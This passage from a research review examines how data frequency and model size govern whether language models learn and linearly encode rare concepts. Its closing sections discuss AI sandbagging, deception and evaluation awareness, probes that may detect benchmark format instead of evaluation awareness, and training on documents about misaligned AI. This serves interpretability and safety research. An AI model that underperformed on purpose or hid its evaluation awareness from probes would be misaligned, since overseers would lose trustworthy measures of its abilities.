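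The other task was modular addition, in which each of the 100 tokens stood for a number from 0 to 99 and the answer was the last two digits of the sum. For example, the correct answer for the tokens for 70 and 45 was the token for 15. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half for testing, so a model had to learn the underlying structure, not just memorise examples, to do well on the test.

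The frequencies ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Over 50,000 batches, the lowest frequency gives about 5,000 examples, or one for each training pair. The researchers also measured how quickly the models learned two natural tasks (simple sums and phrases of the form "it has increased from 20 to") to check that the frequencies of their artificial tasks were realistic.

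Larger models learned rare tasks much better than smaller ones, on both training and test examples. Individual models also learned more frequent tasks earlier. This fits the sequential learning in Chen and colleagues' network without superposition better than the parallel learning in their network with superposition. For modular addition, only the larger models trained with the task at higher frequencies showed grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and only later starts to solve new ones.

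Huang and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the point where they predicted ordinary text equally well. When the comparison task appeared about 10 to 100 times per batch, the models had similar losses on it, so larger models mainly learned it sooner. When it appeared about once per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued. We would expect this pattern if smaller models had a higher frequency threshold.

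### What the activations contained

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model did the comparison task using the direction that encodes a token's place in the order. They took the activations along this direction from one example and inserted them into another. If the original tokens ranked 20th and 50th, replacing the first one's value with that of a token ranked 80th should change the answer from true to false. The model gave the answer that the new rank implied in 96% of cases, so it was using the direction and not just storing it.

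For modular addition, the researchers looked for Fourier modes. A Fourier mode places the numbers around a circle, with the number n at an angle of 2πkn/100 for some whole number k. Adding two numbers then adds their angles, and sums past 99 wrap around the circle. Each point's coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle, so each mode takes up two directions. The researchers counted a mode as present in a layer if it explained more than about 4% of the variation between the average activations for different answers, twice what it would explain if the variation were spread evenly across modes.

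The comparisons varied either the frequency or the size of the model.

| Feature | Comparison by frequency | Comparison by model size |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the tokens | 1B model only | About 10 examples per batch |
| Fourier modes | 1B model only | The highest frequency tested |

Like the order direction, the Fourier modes appeared faster in larger models and at higher training-data frequencies, and models with these features also did well on the test. The experiment by Huang and colleagues is the closest controlled test of whether larger models form linear representations of rarer concepts. They set the frequency, which Merullo and colleagues could not do, and measured the representations, which Gu and colleagues did not do.

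The main gap is that each comparison of model sizes used only one frequency, and neither frequency was low. The token-order comparison used about 10 examples per batch, or 500,000 over 50,000 batches, and at that frequency size mostly affected how quickly a model learned the task. The modular addition comparison used the most common version of the task. The evidence about representations therefore shows that larger models form linear features sooner, but the evidence that they learn tasks smaller models never learn comes mainly from performance.

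The researchers could close much of this gap by measuring the order direction in every model at one example per batch or fewer. If they tested several frequencies, they could also find the lowest one at which each model forms the direction and calculate a threshold exponent from those results.

A smaller problem is that the count of Fourier modes depends on the number of layers. Huang and colleagues added up the modes across all layers, and the 4M model has half as many layers as the others, so its total would tend to be lower even if each of its layers represented the numbers equally well.

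### Spacing and overwriting

The researchers also tested whether language models forget rare tasks between examples, as the toy networks did. They inserted the comparison task at an average of one example per batch, but varied the spacing. One model saw one example in every batch, while others saw examples in groups, from 10 every 10 batches up to 100 every 100 batches. Small gaps made almost no difference, but with larger gaps the models learned the task less well, although the total number of examples was the same. With 100 examples every 100 batches, larger models retained more after each group.

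How often something appears in training therefore only partly determines whether a model learns it. For example, a small model may learn more from 2,000 mentions spread evenly through training than from 2,000 mentions in a few widely separated groups. This also supports the idea that Gu and colleagues' small model forgot the rarer biographies during the longer gaps between their appearances.

Huang and colleagues tested whether training on other text was overwriting what the model had learned about the comparison task. They examined gradients, which give the direction in which training changes the weights, for first-layer neurons that were important for the task. They calculated the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient from all 10,000 examples of the task. A value of 0 means that a small update on the ordinary text neither helps nor harms the task.

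The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 for the 20M model, varying widely from batch to batch. For the 1B model, it was almost zero, at 0.00008 ± 0.02. When a batch contained examples of the task, the similarity between the whole batch's gradient and the task's gradient was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1B model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300M model. The larger model therefore received a more consistent signal from the rare examples, with less interference from other data.

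These measurements support the theory less directly than the spacing experiment does. The 20M model's average of 0.10 is positive, so ordinary text would slightly help the task. The evidence for interference is the large variation around that average. We would also expect some of the difference between the models from geometry alone, because random directions are closer to right angles when there are more dimensions. This may be how width reduces interference, but the measurements don't show how much of the larger model's success it explains.

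Huang and colleagues present reduced interference as only part of the explanation. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn a task, and they can represent more complicated solutions.

Each artificial task also used the same three-token format, with a clear answer and no overlap with the rest of the text. A natural concept appears in many wordings and shares features with related concepts, which could make it easier or harder to learn at the same frequency. The models had at most 4.7 billion parameters and 210 billion training tokens, about a tenth of the text used to train OLMo-7B. Huang and colleagues did not test models trained for much longer.

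## Recall of rare facts across model sizes

Most of the evidence on models larger than those Huang and colleagues trained comes from tests of rare-fact recall. These tests don't need access to activations, so researchers have run them on models with more than a trillion parameters and on commercial models whose weights are private. Larger models recall rarer facts, but how much this implies about linear representations depends on how closely recall correlates with linear encoding.

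### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers to factual questions with estimates of how often the relevant facts appeared in their training text. For a question asking in which city the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found the mentions by running an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of text. An entity linker is a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, so a document about "Alighieri" can still count.

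The counts are rough. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that a third contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% didn't help. Even so, counting documents that contain both names predicted accuracy better than counting documents that contain one of them. Among questions whose two names shared fewer than five documents, the count for either name alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

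BLOOM is a family of open models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters. Its largest model answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest model. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so rare questions weren't simply harder.

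To test whether frequency causes recall, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a dataset of web pages. They then picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and changed little on questions with few, where it had been poor from the start.

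The deletions removed about 30% of the dataset, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, so some of the drop would probably have happened anyway. Still, the experiment gives causal evidence that frequency affects recall. Merullo and colleagues lacked the resources to run a similar experiment on linear encodings, so the evidence that frequency affects linearity in natural text is only correlational.

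### How the forecast has aged

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. They took questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its size. The points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). They extended the line and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people or a strong system trained for the task. Their introduction gives a lower figure of one quadrillion (10^15), which is still about 600 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters. The BLOOM models cover a 300-fold range in size, and the 10^18 estimate assumes the trend continues to a model nearly six million times larger than the largest of them.

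The trend has held up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 93 open models, from 135 million parameters up to DeepSeek V4 Pro, on about 1,300 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Overall accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size.

Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Newer models usually train on much more text, so we would expect them to recall more if exposure were the main limit. This is indirect evidence that capacity limits recall of many obscure facts more than exposure does. However, some newer models refuse to answer more often, which could hide a gain.

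The forecast's weakness is its assumption that accuracy rises in a straight line. In the newer benchmark, accuracy on any single tier follows an S-shaped curve as model size grows. Overall accuracy looks like a straight line only because the tiers' curves rise one after another. Each tenfold increase in size added 30 points on the fourth tier, but only 7 on the easiest, where most models already did well, and 2 on the hardest. A line fitted to the flat start of an S-shaped curve predicts almost no later progress, so it misses the steep rise that follows.

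The sixth tier shows how large this error can be. Accuracy there rose by 7.7 points per tenfold increase in size, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.5%. At that rate, a score of 67% would take about 6 × 10^18 parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67%, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates its size at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The example exaggerates the error, because the tier includes only questions that a particular open model with a trillion parameters got wrong. This selection lowers open models' scores on the tier and flattens the line.

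Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that a lack of capacity to store rare facts no longer explains why the best models recall them poorly, though researchers have usually given that explanation. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To check recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in both directions, such as where a band first played and which band first played there. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, using page views as a measure of popularity.

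| | Least popular fifth of facts | Most popular fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model had stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts it could recall directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Gain in recall from reasoning before answering | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |

The model had stored nearly all the rare facts but often couldn't produce them when asked directly. In the smaller Gemma 3 family, storage was still a major limit. The share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

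Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how Calderon and colleagues defined them. A fact counted as stored if the model passed at least one of two tests, but as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly. The article text may also have helped the model guess. Facts from Wikipedia are fairly prominent, so the result doesn't mean large models have stored nearly everything. Still, the difference between rare and popular facts is much larger for recall than for storage, and the same tests applied to both groups.

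Kandpal and colleagues recommended letting models look facts up instead of relying on scale, and this advice has held up better than their forecast. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, reports near-perfect scores when models can use tools. But looking up a fact adds it to the model's input without changing the weights, so it probably does little to help a probe that depends on a concept the model never learned.

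### A formula for size and frequency

Smith and colleagues combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The most common topic was energy, with 8.6 million works in OpenAlex, and the rarest was school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with scholarly databases, and a language model judged whether it was relevant to the topic. The quality score multiplies the two results, so a real paper on an unrelated topic scores zero.

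One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, so the other four compared its results with human judgments of 288 references. The service agreed with 94% of the judgments, and its only mistakes were failures to confirm real papers.

The researchers fitted the formula to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

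Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives a quality of 0.35 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.62 for one with 405 billion.

The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality, and model size alone explains 42%. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on average, while Qwen3 8B scored 0.05 and cited someone called Smith on all 24 topics.

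The reasoning behind the formula is that a model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference from other facts. Suppose the signal is proportional to f^u, where f is the fact's frequency. The typical overlap between two facts is about 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for storing facts. If N is proportional to P^v, the signal exceeds the interference when

f^u > constant × P^(−v/2),

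so the threshold frequency is proportional to P^(−v/(2u)). If the signal is proportional to frequency and N to the number of parameters, u and v are both 1 and the threshold exponent is 0.5. If N is the width of a layer, v is only about 0.4, because width grows slowly with the parameter count, and the exponent is 0.2.

Smith and colleagues could not measure u or v separately, and they describe this reasoning as motivation for the formula, not a derivation. The good fit therefore doesn't show that interference is what limits recall. A capacity limit could produce a similar S-shaped curve.

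Larger models also tended to recall less-cited papers. Among references that the service had verified and that had a confident match in OpenAlex, the median citation count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten dense models, the median was roughly proportional to model size to the power −0.35. About 10% of the references had no confident match, and these were disproportionately obscure, so the true medians are probably somewhat lower.

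DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give a lower number. The function σ(x) equals 0.90 when x is 2.20, so

log₁₀ P = (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.46 × log₁₀ 32) / 1.48 ≈ 4.52,

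which is about 33 trillion parameters. Rounding in the coefficients can't explain the difference, because it only allows values between about 32 and 35 trillion. But the statistical uncertainty is larger than the discrepancy. Moving the coefficient 1.48 up or down by its standard error of 0.09, with the others fixed, gives anything from 18 to 66 trillion.

The rare topic is also hard because there are so few papers on it, regardless of how frequent each one is. Only 32 works in OpenAlex match it, so listing ten of them means recalling almost a third of the literature. For climate change, a model can list the ten best-known papers out of 1.2 million. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 0.43 on the rare topic comes from a single list of ten references. For this model, the formula predicts 0.91 on climate change, which is close to the actual score, and 0.56 on the rare topic, which is too high. DeepSeek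 V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, and such models did worse overall than the formula for dense models predicts.

### Why the exponents disagree

The formula also implies a threshold exponent of about −3.2. The score stays the same when an increase in 1.48 log₁₀ P cancels a decrease in 0.46 log₁₀ S, so the number of works needed for a given score is proportional to model size to the power −1.48/0.46. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 220,000 works to score 0.5, and one with 405 billion needs about 780. The table compares this exponent with one implied by the co-occurrence thresholds of three models and one measured with invented biographies, both from earlier sections, although the last row is not a threshold exponent.

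| Study | What the researchers measured | Measure of frequency | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | Linear encoding of relations | Average co-occurrence count | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Gu and colleagues | Recall of invented biographies | Share of the training text | 1.15 |
| Smith and colleagues | Quality of scholarly references | Number of works on the topic | 3.2 |
| Smith and colleagues | Median citations of recalled papers (not a threshold) | Citation count | 0.35 |

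The exponents differ by a factor of eight, mostly because each study measured frequency differently. The number of works on a topic is the least direct measure. If one topic has ten times as many papers as another, people probably don't mention its best-known papers ten times as often, since new papers mostly add new facts.

Suppose the frequency of a topic's best-known papers is proportional to S^δ. The threshold exponent for a paper's own frequency is then 3.2 × δ. If δ is 0.36, the exponent equals the 1.15 that Gu and colleagues measured. If δ is between about 0.12 and 0.25, the exponent falls in the range of 0.4 to 0.8 for linear encodings. Smith and colleagues assume that δ is below 1 but could not measure it, so their result is compatible with either of the other exponents.

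The exponent of 3.2 also depends on the scoring. When the researchers counted only whether a model gave the exact title of a real paper, the coefficients were 2.08 and 0.52, which gives an exponent of 4.0. The size coefficient may also include the effect of training data, if the larger models in the sample trained on more or better text.

The first two rows use more direct measures, but one is a count and the other is a share. These give the same exponent only if all the models train on the same amount of text. Merullo and colleagues also averaged over whole relations, whereas Gu and colleagues grouped biographies that had the same frequency.

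The citation exponent of 0.35 describes the typical paper that a model lists, not the rarest one it can recall. Each model listed only ten references per topic, and these were probably skewed toward famous papers. A model that can recall 1,000 papers on malaria prevention could give much the same list as one that can recall 100. The median citation count therefore probably falls more slowly with model size than the threshold for recall does. The exponent is still useful evidence that larger models recall rarer papers, because it is based on the papers themselves and not on the size of the topic.

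Even an accurate count of how often a name appears can be a poor estimate of how often a particular fact appears. For example, every article about a famous bridge gives its name, but few give the year it opened. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, citations and a related measure of researchers' output together explained only about 35% of the variation in how often models recognised computer scientists. After controlling for citations, models recognised researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with distinctive names. For places and institutions with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models answered 73% of questions about names correctly but only 47% of questions about dates. For those with pages in at most five editions, the figures were 30% and 26%.

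Some knowledge hardly depends on the frequency of individual words. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones when the nouns, verbs and adjectives are rare. Replacing common words with ones at least roughly a hundred times rarer lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Accuracy fell most when the answer depended on a property of a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object. Larger models weren't consistently less affected. The drop was smaller in the larger Llama 3.1 model (1.4 points at 70B, 1.9 at 8B) but bigger in the larger Qwen2.5 model (1.6 points at 72B, 0.6 at 7B). A model can apply grammar it learned from common words to a rare word, but it has to learn a person's birthday from text about that person. We therefore shouldn't expect one threshold exponent to fit every kind of knowledge.

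### Recall without linear encoding, and the reverse

For most of the relations Merullo and colleagues tested, recall is a fairly good guide to linear encoding. In OLMo-7B, the number of co-occurrences correlated almost as strongly with accuracy (0.74) as with causality (0.82).

Only two of the 24 relations had accuracy far above causality, and both were rare. One links products to the companies that make them, and the other links stars to their constellations. The average co-occurrence count for the star-constellation relation was only about a hundredth of OLMo-7B's threshold for linear encoding. Recall is therefore least reliable as a stand-in for linearity among rare facts, which are the subject of this report.

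Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts. It may use a separate nonlinear process for each star, or a linear encoding that their method misses. The counts may also be too low, for instance if many texts write the constellation Boötes without its diaeresis. Undercounting could explain good recall at such a low count, but it would not explain why causality was so much lower than accuracy.

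Causality can also exceed accuracy. Early in training, the relation between a dish and its country had 65% causality but only 42% accuracy. This is possible because causality doesn't require the model's original answers to be correct. A model might wrongly place a dish in Spain, yet still answer "Japan" after an edit that moves the dish's vector in the direction for Japan. It would then have a linear encoding of national origin before it had learned where many dishes come from. Merullo and colleagues found that such gaps closed as training continued.

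Calderon and colleagues' results are further evidence that poor recall doesn't rule out an encoding. Gemini 3 Pro failed to directly recall more than a third of the rare facts it had stored. Some of those facts might have linear encodings that a probe could detect, but the tests used only the model's answers, so they don't show how the facts were stored.

Recall and linear encoding may also depend on different kinds of size. Among mixture-of-experts models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while the number used on each token explained 41%. Adding experts increases the total without widening the activation vector. If interference between features depends mainly on width, as the theories in the previous section suggest, adding experts could let a model recall many more rare facts without making its features easier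 for a linear probe to read.

Better recall in larger models is therefore strong evidence that they store rarer facts, but weak evidence that they encode those facts linearly. The next step is to measure both recall and linear encoding in the same models. Kandpal et al. and Merullo et al. have both studied GPT-J with counts from the Pile, but on different facts. Testing one set of facts across several model sizes would show whether the thresholds for recall and linear encoding fall together as models grow, or whether the gap seen for stars widens.

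## What frequency means for an abstract safety-relevant concept

Merullo and colleagues counted facts by searching for a subject and an object. Deception, deliberate underperformance on tests, and awareness of being evaluated have no such pair to search for, so we have to decide what counts as an example of deception before we can ask whether larger models need fewer examples of it.

### Three ways to count one concept

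Text can name an abstract concept, describe it in other words, or be an instance of it. Each form has its own count, as the table shows for deliberate underperformance.

| What to count | Example | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the term | A paper on AI evaluations that discusses "sandbagging" | The word usually has other meanings, such as building flood defences |
| Descriptions in other words | "She got the questions wrong on purpose so they would put her in the easier class" | There is no fixed phrase to search for |
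| Instances of the behaviour | A story in which a pool hustler loses the first three games | The text may never reveal that the losses are deliberate |

The three counts probably differ by orders of magnitude. "Sandbagging" is a rare technical term in writing about AI, but people have long underperformed on purpose. Some golfers play badly to keep a generous handicap, and some employees botch a task to avoid being asked again.

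Instances are the hardest to count, and a model may also learn the least from them. A deliberate mistake looks like an honest one unless the surrounding text shows that the person could do better. Training encourages a model to encode the intention only if this helps it predict the text, as when a hustler loses on purpose and then starts winning once the stakes rise. A model could learn more from one sentence that explains the trick than from a thousand unexplained mistakes.

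No one seems to have published any of these counts for deliberate underperformance. Researchers could get the first with the search tools that Merullo and colleagues used, and estimate the second by having a language model classify a random sample of documents. If one document in 100,000 describes the behaviour, a sample of a million would contain about ten, enough for a rough estimate.

The nearest published figure is for text about AI in general. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) used a keyword filter to remove such text from a training dataset, and the filter flagged 9.30% of the data, or about 46 billion of 500 billion tokens. It caught any document that named an AI company or used a term like "transformer", and any that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". The researchers accepted many false positives to miss as little as possible. One flagged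 article was about the ethics of military AI and a robot that finds land mines. The figure is therefore a loose upper limit on text about AI misbehaviour, and sandbagging is only a small part of that. It also leaves out nearly all text about people who underperform on purpose.

Text about people who deliberately underperform counts toward the concept's frequency only if the model uses the same direction for them as for AI systems that do so. In that case, the concept is common, and even small models may have enough examples to learn it. If the model uses separate directions, only text about AI counts, and the concept is rare.

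### Defining a concept by contrasting prompts

In practice, researchers define abstract concepts through examples. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using contrasting sets of prompts, then checked them on benchmark questions and real user requests. Benchmark questions also look different from ordinary requests, and a model has probably seen far more text formatted like a test than text about AI systems noticing that they are being tested.

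*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates benchmark format from evaluation context. When prompts had a benchmark format but a deployment context, standard probes labelled more than 94% of them as evaluations at every layer tested. Probes trained on paired prompts, where format no longer predicted context, learned to distinguish the two contexts.

A probe for a rare concept can score well by detecting a common one. If researchers used standard probes to measure the frequency threshold for evaluation awareness, they might instead measure the threshold for the multiple-choice format.

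### Building a rare concept from common ones

A model may not need many examples of a rare concept if it can build that concept from common ones. Deliberate underperformance involves a test, a wrong answer and an intention to mislead. Suppose each of these has its own direction, with a reading of 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The readings add up to 3 when all three are present and at most 2 otherwise, so a linear probe with a cut-off of 2.5 can detect the combination even if the model has no separate direction for it.

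However, the combined probe also adds up the interference from three readings. In the earlier example, with a width of 2,048 and 100 other active features, a probe for one feature gives a false alarm on about 1.2% of texts without it. If the interference in the three readings is independent, the combined probe gives a false alarm on about 10% of texts that contain two of the three parts. Doubling the width lowers the single-feature rate 17-fold, to 0.07%, but the combined rate only threefold, to 3%. Detection would therefore improve more slowly with model size for combined concepts than for single features.

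Adding the readings for each part also ignores how the parts relate. A student who honestly fails a test and then lies about the grade has taken a test, given wrong answers and tried to mislead someone, but has not underperformed on purpose. To distinguish this from deliberate underperformance, the model must encode whether the wrong answers were themselves the deception. It may need a separate feature for this, and enough examples to learn it.

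Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found that a model can produce some safety-relevant behaviours without changes to its existing weights. They froze Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small instruction-following model, and added new words to its vocabulary. For each word, they trained only the embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input, on 2,100 examples of a behaviour. When prompted with "Give me a [new word] answer", using the word trained on deliberately wrong answers, the model gave answers about as wrong as the training examples. Words for flattery and refusal worked about as well, but the word for long answers achieved only 36% of the intended increase in length. The model could also follow several new words in one prompt.

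Since nothing else in the model changed, it must already have had what it needed to give wrong answers on request. Wrong answers and flattery are common concepts with ordinary names, which makes this less surprising. The experiment tested whether the new words controlled the model and did not test whether a probe could detect it hiding an ability. But it shows that a 4-billion-parameter model can produce a behaviour in response to a name that never appeared in its training text.

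If models build abstract concepts from parts in this way, the threshold that matters is the one for the rarest part, or for the relation that joins the parts. The frequency of the whole concept would then matter less, and so would any fall in the threshold as models grow.

### The toxicity experiment

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of how frequency affects an abstract concept. It varied the amount of toxic text in a model's training data, then measured how well probes and steering worked.

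Li and colleagues started with a toy transformer whose activation vectors had only four entries. Its training data came from three random processes that cycled through the same four tokens in different ways. Each combination of process and token was a feature, so the model had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. They defined a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature, ignoring the sign. For example, three directions in a plane can be spaced so that each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third's entanglement falls to 0.17 while that of the other two rises to 0.94.

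The researchers then reduced the data from one process and trained the model ten times on each mixture. The features of the rare process were more entangled than the others. With more data from that process, their entanglement fell sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8. The lowest possible average is 0.43, so even the common features were far from ideally spaced.

The main experiment used OLMo-1B models trained on a fixed amount of filtered web text from C4, plus enough posts from the forum 4chan to make up between 0% and 25% of the training text. The totals ranged from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens, with two models trained on each mixture. Of the three counts, adding 4chan posts mostly raises the number of instances of toxicity, not discussions of it.

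A linear probe was fitted to each attention head, using 8,960 statements that people had rated for toxicity. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher with 25% 4chan data in training than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). This gain is small, but the number of highly accurate heads, which are the ones that matter for steering, also grew.

Li and colleagues steered the models by changing the activations of the 30 most accurate heads at three strengths. The table shows the toxicity of the models' outputs on prompts from the ToxiGen dataset, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the models' loss on ordinary web text. A higher loss means that steering did more damage to the model's general ability.

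| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but with steering it was much less toxic. Medium and strong steering also damaged it more than they damaged the clean model, although we might expect a less entangled direction to cause fewer side effects. The same setting may push harder in one model than in the other, so it is fairer to compare results at a similar loss. On that basis the 4chan model is clearly better, because weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, with far less damage.

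The benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan data. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less so than the steered clean model. More exposure therefore doesn't always make a concept easier to control, perhaps because it also strengthens the behaviour that steering has to overcome. The 4chan data also helped when models were trained on pairs of better and worse answers, after which toxicity was 38.9 with no 4chan data and 27.5 with 10%.

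This experiment fills part of the gap that Merullo and colleagues left, because the researchers varied the frequency themselves and studied an abstract concept. But it provides little evidence about rare concepts, since even the lowest nonzero share, 5%, was about a billion tokens of 4chan. The researchers also measured entanglement only in the toy model, so their claim that toxicity became less entangled in the language models relies on probes and steering.

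It also doesn't test the effect of scale, because every language model was the same size. That size is unclear, since the paper describes a network with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, which would normally have about 350 million parameters, not a billion.

### Training on text about AI misbehaviour

Tice and colleagues varied text much closer to the concepts that matter for safety. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with or without the text their filter caught. For two more models, they kept that text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a difficult choice and behave well or badly. They gave the models scenarios about topics such as deception, power-seeking and sandbagging, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any training as an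 assistant.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching synthetic documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results measure behaviour. Tice and colleagues did not test whether the models encoded deception or sandbagging linearly, but they released the models so that others could. Each matching scenario had about 2,800 documents of each kind. That is more than the 1,000 to 2,000 co-occurrences at which the two larger models tested by Merullo and colleagues reliably encoded factual relations. Probing the released models could show whether a similar amount of text is enough for a model to encode an abstract concept linearly. Testing whether larger models need less text would also require training a second set of models at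 another size. Tice and colleagues put the cost at about $35,000 per model at the current size.

A larger replication, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, added 340 million tokens of the same documents during the midtraining of a model about the size of o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and training as an assistant. On scenarios like those in the documents, the model trained on good behaviour did best and the one trained on bad behaviour did worst. On most tests of ordinary chat, however, the two performed similarly, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set of documents. On tasks where the models acted as agents, the three did not clearly differ.

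OpenAI suggests that both sets may make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently in later training. This would fit the toxicity results, since both sets expose the model more to the same concepts. But OpenAI also measured only behaviour, so we don't know whether either set improved the model's representation of those concepts.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined representations in models with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers rewrote harmful web text to explain why it was harmful, and introduced it at different points in training. Linear probes separated safe from unsafe text best when the rewritten text was included from the start. The effect was small unless the researchers also inserted a special tag into harmful passages, so that training directly favored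 encoding the difference. Models that received the rewritten text earlier also saw more of it, so either timing or frequency could explain the result.

| Study | Model size | What the researchers varied | Measured representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | OLMo-1B | Share of toxic text | Yes |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Text about AI behaviour | No |
| OpenAI | About the size of o4-mini | Text about AI behaviour | No |
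| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | When rewritten harmful text first appears | Yes |

Removing training text seems to affect facts and behaviours differently. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text related to biological threats stayed ignorant of the subject even after attempts to restore the knowledge. Filtering out toxic or generally harmful text did not give reliable protection of this kind. One explanation is that models need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. Another is that they can rebuild such behaviour from the common concepts that remain, for example by inferring a lot about insults from ordinary arguments, whereas they can't infer a laboratory protocol from text that never mentions it.

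The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, and found that this worked better in larger models, across a hundredfold range of sizes. This result is compatible with a threshold that falls as models grow. Larger models should learn more from whatever the filter misses, but models trained on unfiltered text also learn more as they grow, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models can widen even if both learn rarer things.

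### What later training can add

Later training might give a model a direction for a concept that pretraining didn't, but this doesn't seem necessary for common character traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for steering vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They prompted the model to write as a character with or without the trait, and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens.

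Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. The assistant had therefore retained these directions from pretraining. The evil vector reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one barely worked even at the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the order in which the vectors developed to how common and how simple each trait is, but they didn't count examples of any trait. In Apertus-8B, a model with different training data, the humorous vector worked better.

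Later training can still reorganise what a model learned in pretraining. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that the weights OLMo-3-7B uses for harmful responses gradually became more separate from the rest of the model between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The separation was stronger in larger models. However, this evidence comes from removing weights, not from looking for directions.

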